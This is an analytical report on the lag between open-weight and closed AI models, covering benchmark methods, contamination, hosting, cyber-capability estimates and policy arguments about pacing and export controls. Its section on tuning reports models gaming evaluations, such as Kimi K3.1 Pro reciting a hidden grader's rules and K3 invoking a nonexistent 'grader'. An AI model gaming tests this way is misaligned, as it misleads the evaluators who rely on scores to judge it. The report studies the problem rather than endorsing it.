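OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, was the first model to pass several thresholds. R1 passed some of them on January 20, 2025, a delay of 130 days, or 4.3 months. If the same two models come first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts only once for that benchmark.

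One open release can match several scores that closed models reached at different times. Suppose new closed models reach 30%, 35%, 40% and 45% on a test on the first of January, February, March and April. On August 1, an open model raises the best open score from 28% to 45%. The four delays are 7, 6, 5 and 4 months, which average 5.5, although the new model is 4 months behind. The day before its release, the open side was more than 7 months behind, so 5.5 is closer than 4 to the average lag over the whole period. Ihle's lags therefore tend to be longer than those measured at release, such as the ones for Kimi K3.

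A threshold counts toward the lag only after an open model passes it. This excludes gaps that have not yet closed, but the same rule applies at every date, so the latest lag is comparable with earlier ones.

### What the method needs instead of a common scale

The method uses only the order of scores within each benchmark, so nobody has to decide how many points on one test equal a point on another. Once a test is saturated, it stops producing measurements. But a test with more thresholds can contribute more measurements, which in effect gives it more weight. Ihle spaced the thresholds more closely on ARC-AGI-2, where several models had similar scores.

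The method needs results for every important model. The measured delay is too long if an open model that would have passed a threshold early was never tested, and too short if the missing model was closed. Few benchmarks have complete results, so someone has to judge whether a missing model would have changed each delay much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and its reasons are public. Ihle overruled some of them, always to include a delay that Opus had rejected.

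The first model to pass a threshold also tends to have had a lucky score. This favors closed models if evaluators test more of them, as they usually do. Suppose ten closed models and three open ones are all equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best closed score will be about 2 points higher than the best open one on average. On a test where the frontier gains 2 points a month, that adds about a month to the measured lag.

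The scores also vary in quality.

| Who produced the scores | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, same setup for every model | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly one evaluator, with reservations | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |
| Many scores from developers or other submitters | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

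About 70% of the GSM8K scores come from developers' own reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, every first crossing by an open model rests on a score that its developer reported or that Ihle found in another public source. Outright exaggeration is probably a minor problem, since Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs for models from 2023 to 2025 and most of them agreed closely. But an accurate score can still mislead if the model saw the questions in training.

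### Training on the test questions

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for direct evidence of this in four open base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 public benchmarks, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. One reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

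| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average without leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, so contamination can decide a ranking, but the amount of contamination varies enormously between developers. Three of Ihle's public tests, GSM8K, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, are among the 20 benchmarks, and DeepSeek's base model reproduced less than 1% of the questions on each. This suggests that word-for-word memorization is not the main reason open models look closer on public tests. DeepSeek's training data may still have been contaminated, because a model can learn from questions without reciting them.

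### Tuning to familiar tests

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its actual questions. Qin and colleagues tested for this with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a public software benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination, according to Epoch AI, so new questions alone may not prevent this kind of training. The scores could also have fallen because the changed tasks are harder.

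Terminal-Bench 4.0 provides more specific evidence. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on it in October. One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but does not specify vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

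In July, K3 had shown a milder sign of tuning to benchmarks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reported that the model kept referring to a "grader" during biology tasks, even when there was none. On those tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then about five months old, whereas its coding scores were close to those of the newest closed models.

But closed models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and training leakage, and its discussion of contamination covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has a public part and a part built from private commercial code. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public part and 17.8% on the private part, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%.

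Tuning can explain the difference between public and private lags only if open models' scores drop more than closed models' scores on unfamiliar tests. Qin and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results can't show whether this happens. The best test would run leading open and closed models on public and private versions of the same tasks and compare how much each group's scores drop.

People who follow open models closely think they are somewhat more tuned to benchmarks than closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) judges that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores, and that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores. But Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to say that Chinese labs keep up only by overfitting to benchmarks.

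### Hosting services that weaken open models

Evaluators with private benchmarks don't want to send secret questions to the company that trains the model. For open models, they can use an independent hosting service that promises not to keep the data. METR does this, as do Epoch AI for FrontierMath and Ihle for WeirdML. If the host runs the model badly, the model's score falls and the open-weight lag looks longer.

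Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that the choice of host caused more variation in scores than anything else, especially for open models. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. The hosts did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. This can affect the measured lag because the first open model to pass a threshold is usually new.

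An open model's score can depend on which service hosts it. *Token Arena* (2026) measured 19 services running the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and reports a spread of 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics test. In measurements by Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduced, six of eleven hosts scored 93.3% with one model, four scored between 80% and 90%, and the last, which offered a compressed version, scored 36.7%. Different output isn't always worse, though. *DiFR* (2025), an audit of hosts running Llama 3.1 8B, notes that some of the variation may come from harmless differences in how hosts format prompts.

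On a test where the frontier gains 2 points a month, hosting would have to lower open models' scores by about 8 points to explain the whole four-month difference between public and private lags. A bad host could do that, but careful evaluators try several hosts and check their results against known scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and still found it far behind on the private PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2. Hosting probably lengthens some private lags without being the main cause of the difference.

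### Leaks to closed developers, and different skills

Four of the eight private tests are not fully private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which affects both versions of the test. When someone evaluates a closed model on the ARC-AGI tests, the problems pass through the developer's own service. If this access helped closed models, they would pass thresholds too early, and the open-weight lag measured on private tests would be too long.

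These leaks can't explain every long lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 forerunner of Ihle's analysis, used only WeirdML, which one evaluator runs and keeps private. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched the advance it represented. But not every private test shows a long lag. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, which Ihle counts as private, though Mozilla fitted trend lines instead of timing when models crossed thresholds.

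The two sets of tests also cover different skills. The public set is mostly exam questions, mathematics problems and coding. The private set has abstract puzzles, unusual machine-learning tasks, long stories, research-level mathematics and long software tasks. Ihle found the longest lags in reasoning, but all three reasoning tests are private, so the longer lags could be due to the skill, the secrecy or both.

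CAISI's results suggest that the skill being tested affects the gap even among public tests. V4 Pro was well behind Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking challenges, but slightly ahead on public mathematics tests. Tuning and differences in the skills tested are therefore the most plausible explanations for most of the difference, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Ihle's code and data are public, so anyone could repeat the comparison with the six tests in the first row of the table of score sources. That would remove the developer-reported scores and the known leaks, but the tests would still measure different skills.

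### Today's models shape the tests

Cloutier and colleagues write that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." People create a benchmark to show differences between the models of the time, developers raise their models' scores until the benchmark saturates, and attention then moves to a new one. Lambert estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months. The tests available on any date are therefore not a random sample of useful tasks.

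How a benchmark's builder filters the questions can widen or narrow the gap between models. Suppose a closed model solves 80 of 100 possible questions and an open model solves 60, with 55 solved by both.

| Questions the builder keeps | Number | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80% | 60% |
| Those that at least one model fails | 45 | 56% | 11% |
| Those that the closed model fails | 20 | 0% | 25% |

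Removing the questions both models solve more than doubles the closed model's lead. Keeping only the questions the closed model gets wrong, a natural way to build a "hard" test, puts the open model ahead.

Ihle also requires tests to have good results for both open and closed models over a long period, so tests of new kinds of work seldom qualify. Lambert expects open models to struggle in specialized fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data are harder to get, but says there is very little evidence yet. Ihle suspects that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, since all developers train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to turn into benchmarks, but labels this as speculation. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, say Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite of agentic tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly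 because of the software around it.

The choice of tests does not always favor open models. Lambert cites WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two of Ihle's eight private tests, as benchmarks where open models are very far behind, but adds that they are unexpectedly strong on countless others.

### Is the lag growing?

In reply to doubts about the data, Ihle says that the public and private tests, which have no benchmark in common, show essentially the same trend. According to Ihle, this suggests that the trend is real but doesn't demonstrate it. The agreement also makes it less likely that a fault in one or two tests produced the trend. But the two sets are not independent, because they share many models and release dates, and a major release such as R1 can bend both curves at once.

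The low point in January 2025 also depends on which thresholds R1 passed. Open-weight models took very different amounts of time to catch up with o1-preview on different measures.

| Measure | First open model to catch up | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Several thresholds in Ihle's analysis | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues' composite | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| WeirdML | None by August 2025 | More than 11 months |

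Ihle's method records a short delay in January 2025 on benchmarks where R1 caught up, and a longer delay on the others, dated to when a later model caught up. Some of the growth in the recorded lag after R1 therefore comes from gaps that had been open since September 2024.

Other measures do not show the lag growing. The lag that yaroslavvb measured on the Artificial Analysis index has shrunk since its widest point, at DeepSeek V3. Ihle's lag was narrowest at R1, only weeks later. Starting one trend at V3 and the other at R1 helps explain why they run in opposite directions. Epoch AI's averages for open models barely changed between its two periods, and Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, described a steady gap of about six months. The difference between public and private tests is better supported than the claim that the lag is growing.

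Ihle's data also end before Kimi K3. In December, Raschka calculated a 93-day lag for K3.1 Pro, which is shorter than either of Ihle's ranges, but K3.1 Pro is the model that recalled hidden rules from Terminal-Bench. Measuring its lag on Ihle's private tests would help show how much of the apparent catch-up extends to unfamiliar tasks.

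## Cyber capability: several lags within one domain

An index of a single domain doesn't have to weigh skill in mathematics against skill in software. In 2026 three organizations estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Their estimates range from about four to about seven months, a much narrower range than that of the general estimates for Kimi K3.

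The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill. The easiest are suitable for a technically minded novice, while the eight hardest usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. The second uses simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a long attack on its own. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

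CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a separate cyber rating in its July assessment. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Budget | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 5 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
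| | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Same | Same | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | 100 million tokens per run | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | Same | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older benchmarks | 300 messages per task (ExploitBench), 1 million weighted tokens (CTF-Archive) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
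| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber ECI | Varies by benchmark | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

AISI's lags of four and seven months are for the same model, so the difference between them cannot be a change over time. The token budget probably doesn't explain it, because the open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI ran its full set of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the original budget. The more likely explanation is the kind of task. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks.

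The headline range of "4 to 7 months" leaves out the worst result. V4 Pro did worse on the networks than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the cyber frontier even when it was new. The frontier must therefore have passed V4 Pro's level more than seven months before V4 Pro came out. Press coverage sometimes gives only the four-month figure, as in the headline of The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

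Epoch AI's figure differs from CAISI's mostly because they count from different dates. AISI and CAISI count back from the open model's release, while Lee and Barry count back from October, although GLM-5.3 was released in August. Counting from August gives a lag of roughly four to five months.

The choice of reference model can also make lag estimates look more different than they are. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GPT-5.5 was already about two months old when GLM-5.2 came out, so this estimate is compatible with a lag of four months or more behind the frontier.

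AISI has the best evidence of a real change. It measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and it used the 70-task subset in 2026 to compare new results with old ones. The fall to four or five months on those tasks is therefore probably real. The lag of nearly seven months on networks is within the 2025 range, so it doesn't show narrowing. By December, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

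It is harder to tell whether open models are further behind in cyber than in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber and four months for general capability, but the general lag rises to six months under Epoch AI's stricter rule for catching up. CAISI's two ratings of GLM-5.2 show a smaller lag in cyber than overall, at about four months and six months.

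These estimates answer a defined question, and once their dates are aligned, most fall between four and seven months. AISI also acknowledges that it probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, and that its results cannot be extended to other capabilities. But the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The first version of Epoch AI's cyber index, in June, included AISI's short tasks and networks, ExploitBench, and both of the older benchmarks that CAISI uses.

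### Different skills within cyber

Even within cyber, which model is ahead can depend on the benchmark. CAISI used two cyber benchmarks in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beats gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, by 8 points on CVE-Bench but loses to it by 9.5 on Cybench. GPT-5 leads Kimi K2 Thinking by 15 points on CVE-Bench and 33.5 on Cybench. A cyber index therefore has to weight its tests, just as a general capability index does.

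The ranking of the leading models also depends on the benchmark. In CAISI's July table, Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in exploiting a known weakness, but lost by 5 points on CTF-Archive. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's own results show GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailing both on ExploitBench. Someone who looked only at CyberGym would conclude that the gap had closed.

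In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were also close to saturation, which made them look about equal. Newer, harder tests then showed a large difference in how well the two models exploit vulnerabilities.

The same article separates exploiting weaknesses from finding them. In June, no unsaturated benchmark existed for finding weaknesses in source code, so the cyber index mostly measures exploitation. A six-month lag on the index is therefore weak evidence of how far open models trail at finding weaknesses, a skill that matters at least as much to people defending software.

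Building the index also required judgment. Some tasks in ExploitGym, another exploitation test, are probably impossible, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks, and a model that scores 50% gets credit for 77%. Epoch AI checked that any ceiling of 50% or more would give similar results. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general data and rates models with results on as few as two. It also stretches the scale so that cyber scores rise at the same overall pace as general ones, which means the index cannot show whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability. In October the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171 and GLM-5.3 scored 160, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores come from only a few tests.

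### Kimi K3's rating from 41 tasks

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Because of how they had to host the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests. K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, all involving Chrome's JavaScript engine. The other models' ratings come from more tasks and more kinds of cyber skill.

The two institutes gave K3 a wider margin of error for this reason. But as with CAISI's other ratings, the margin doesn't account for the choice of tests. Kimi K2 Thinking's results show how much a rating based on one cyber benchmark can depend on which benchmark is used.

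Small differences on ExploitBench also need careful interpretation. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's July 8 assessment and 24% in the joint assessment later that month, a difference of 3 points for the same model. K3 scored 32%, which is 8 points above GLM-5.2's higher score.

The gap to the leading US models is too large for such differences to matter. The table combines the institutes' results with averages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

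| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' maximum capability. The public versions have these safeguards, so an ordinary user would get less help from the US models than the last column suggests.

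### What an average can hide

On ExploitBench, a model earns credit for each of 16 stages it reaches on each task. The most severe outcome is running any code on the target, which gives an attacker control of it. K3's score of 32% is equivalent to about 5 of the 16 stages per task.

Many different results would produce the same average. One model might reach five stages on every task and never gain control of a target. Another might get full marks on 13 of the 41 tasks and nothing on the rest, which also averages 32%. Both would have the same score in an index, but only the second could take over a computer. K3 resembles the first because it got about two-fifths of the leading models' average score but achieved none of their most severe outcomes.

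Harm may depend more on such thresholds than on averages, since an attack that stops partway may achieve little. AI companies' safety policies also rely on thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes them as points at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. It adds that they can be difficult to set and evaluate.

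A count of zero contains little information. If a model had a 7% chance of success on each task, it would still fail all 41 about 5% of the time, so 0 of 41 doesn't rule out occasional success. The zero count also makes K3 and GLM-5.2 look identical, although K3 was ahead on both average measures. An average can show a model approaching a threshold before it crosses it.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and they described its Mythos Preview, announced in April, as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits this way. In their tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*.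 The two models are nearly level on this measure, although GLM-5.3 is five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 launched about four months after Mythos Preview.

### Reliability and cost

A model can cross a capability threshold once without crossing it reliably. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. At those rates, K3 would need ten runs on average for each success, and the closed models fewer than two. If runs cost the same, each success would cost six or seven times as much with K3. The closed models' cost advantage would disappear if K3's runs cost a seventh as much or less.

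AISI's cost estimates show that price differences can be much larger than that. The estimates use each developer's advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other services, so real costs may differ.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
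| Short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

V4 Pro has the longer lag on both kinds of test but is by far the cheaper of the two open models. Neither a lag in months nor a success rate reflects that price difference. A lower price allows more attempts at a task, but these can make up for weaker ability only if the model has some chance of succeeding. Repeated attempts are also easier in AISI's simulated networks than in most real ones, because there are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

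For some purposes, a price is more informative than a lag. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, report that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A security team can compare that figure with what an attacker might be willing to spend. Still, the ability to produce exploits cheaply does not automatically lead to harm. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Blanco, who cites an article by Nathan Lambert.

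### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also lower a domain score deliberately. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above K3's 33% (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cut frank and unusual for a product launch. Outsiders can't test the version that scored 90.5%, only the released weights.

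General scores rose meanwhile. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro overtook the leading open-weight models (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). None of that index's four categories is cybersecurity, and the general ECI contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so the cut would hardly affect either one. Even in an index like CAISI's in May, where one hacking test had a fifth of the weight, a fall of 9.5 points on that test would lower the average by only 1.9 points, which modest gains on other tests would offset.

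The rise from 33% also took only three months, and K3.1 Pro differs from K3 mainly in its later training, not the underlying model. K3's weakness in July was therefore a poor guide to what Moonshot could do in October. The Decoder suggested that K3 was weak because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests. A US official has accused Moonshot of such copying, but K3's cyber scores alone cannot show whether it happened.

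K3.1 Pro remained fairly close to the frontier even though Moonshot deliberately weakened it before release. In AISI's December tests, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither model completed the hardest network. That puts K3.1 Pro four to five months behind when it was announced. The lag may have been shorter for the model Moonshot had before weakening it.

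## How gap figures are used in arguments about racing, pacing and open release

Officials, companies and commentators cite gap figures in arguments about regulation, chip exports, slowing AI development and releasing model weights. Each argument depends on a particular kind of gap, and the figure cited often measures a different one.

| Argument | What it depends on | What most published figures measure |
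|---|---|---|
| A lead shows that a policy works | The lead with the policy compared with the lead without it | The lead at one time |
| A lead gives time to slow down for safety | A forward-looking lag in dangerous capabilities, including those of unreleased models | A backward-looking lag, averaged over many skills, in released models |
| A lag gives defenders time to prepare | The time until a downloadable model crosses a specific threshold | How long ago closed models reached the open model's level |
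| A lead gives a country an advantage | Capability, compute, deployment and adoption | Capability |

### A lead as proof that a policy works

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has cited CAISI's evaluations as evidence of American leadership. In October 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek "lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering" and thanked President Trump for the AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. Two of the three DeepSeek models CAISI had tested, R1 and its May 2025 update, came out before the July 2025 plan, so the plan can't explain their weaknesses.

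In July 2026, after the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, Lutnick posted that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and credited the country's "innovators and technologists". UK AISI and CAISI had called their assessment preliminary and limited it to cyber capabilities. K3 was far behind on those tests, but they don't show how far behind it was overall.

Days earlier, the White House technology advisor David Sacks had drawn the opposite lesson from K3. He called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had topped Arena's front-end code leaderboard for the first time, and used the result to argue for light regulation (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed US immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned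 America's $1 trillion of AI investment, given how much less China had spent.

Lutnick and Sacks could both be right about the results, since one cited hacking tests and the other cited votes on web pages. But neither result shows what caused the gap. To credit or blame a policy for the gap, you would have to estimate what the gap would have been without the policy, or at least compare the gap on the same tests before and after it. CAISI's evaluations are poorly suited to that comparison because the agency changed its tests between evaluations.

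### Export controls and the size of the gap

Supporters of controls on advanced chips can cite a large gap as evidence that the controls work, or a small one as evidence that they need tightening. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, gave the controls much of the credit for a widening gap in hardware. According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI.

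Opponents can reverse both readings by calling the controls unnecessary if the gap is large and saying they have failed if it is small. A lag in months can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the lag would be without controls.

Hardware figures are closer to what the controls directly affect, but a gap in chips does not reliably produce a matching gap in models. A month after Feith described the widening chip gap, Kimi K3 came within about 1.5 months of the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. New chips take time to affect finished models, and Chinese developers may have learned from American models' answers. Mahmood, who told a House committee in April 2026 that China was "about seven months behind", asked Congress to act against the theft of American AI. If copying accounts for much of China's progress, tighter chip controls alone would widen the gap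 less than their supporters expect.

Some policy arguments cite a gap figure without depending on it. In an August letter, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind" and pressed CAISI to resume publishing results on how those models manipulate content. Those results would be about as useful if the lag were eight months.

### Treating a lead as time for safety work

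In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend). His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments.

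The size of the lead matters because Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (reported in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" and usually within a few months of each other (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

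A lead of 6 to 12 months is too short to cover most of the "year or two" that Amodei wants, so the plan also depends on slowing China through agreements or export controls. Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, that the US lead is "nowhere near that long", and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

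The AI Futures Project also estimated how much time different measures would gain. Under a "waiting period", a company must wait a set time before using a new model for AI research.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for each new model | 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

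These are model-based forecasts with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. They suggest that delaying one activity by several weeks shortens a lead by less than that, because a company that postpones a training run can continue its other research. By this estimate, Anthropic's delay shortened the US lead and postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days each, although six more weeks of security work before training may be valuable in itself.

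### An example: spending three months of lead

Suppose all the leading US developers stop improving their models for three months to work on safety, and want to still be ahead when they resume. If the Chinese developers need L months to reach today's frontier at their present pace, the remaining lead is L − 3 months. If they move r times as fast, it is L/r − 3 months. The table applies these formulas to four published lags, treating each for now as an estimate of L.

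| Lag | Where the lag comes from | Lead left if the rival's pace stays the same | Lead left if the rival goes 50% faster | Pace at which the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | −1.5 months | −2.0 months | 0.5 times the present pace |
| 4 months | GLM-5.2, cyber tests | 1.0 month | −0.3 months | 1.3 times |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | 5.0 months | 2.3 months | 2.7 times |
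| 11 months | Forecast to match Mythos Preview | 8.0 months | 4.3 months | 3.7 times |

The plan fails with a lag of 1.5 months unless the rival slows to less than half its present pace. It works with lags of four, eight and eleven months if the rival's pace stays the same, but with a four-month lag it fails if the rival speeds up by more than a third. Only the eight- and eleven-month lags leave a comfortable margin.

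Only the 11-month lag is forward-looking, and the difference between forward-looking and backward-looking lags can determine whether the plan works. Mozilla's figures for open and closed models give a backward-looking lag of 4.4 months and a forward-looking lag of 3.1 months. A three-month pause would appear to leave 1.4 months of lead by the backward-looking lag, but only about three days by the forward-looking one.

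The starting date also matters. The 11-month forecast runs from April 2026, so even if it was right, a pause that began when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July would have left 4.7 months rather than 8.

Several other assumptions could make the plan fail even with a long lag:

- **No theft.** Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that China could gain much or all of the lead overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets.
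- **Full participation.** If one US company pauses alone, it may lose its place to another US company within weeks, whatever the Chinese developers do.
- **Useful safety work.** Keeping the lead achieves little if three months is too short to make the next models safer.

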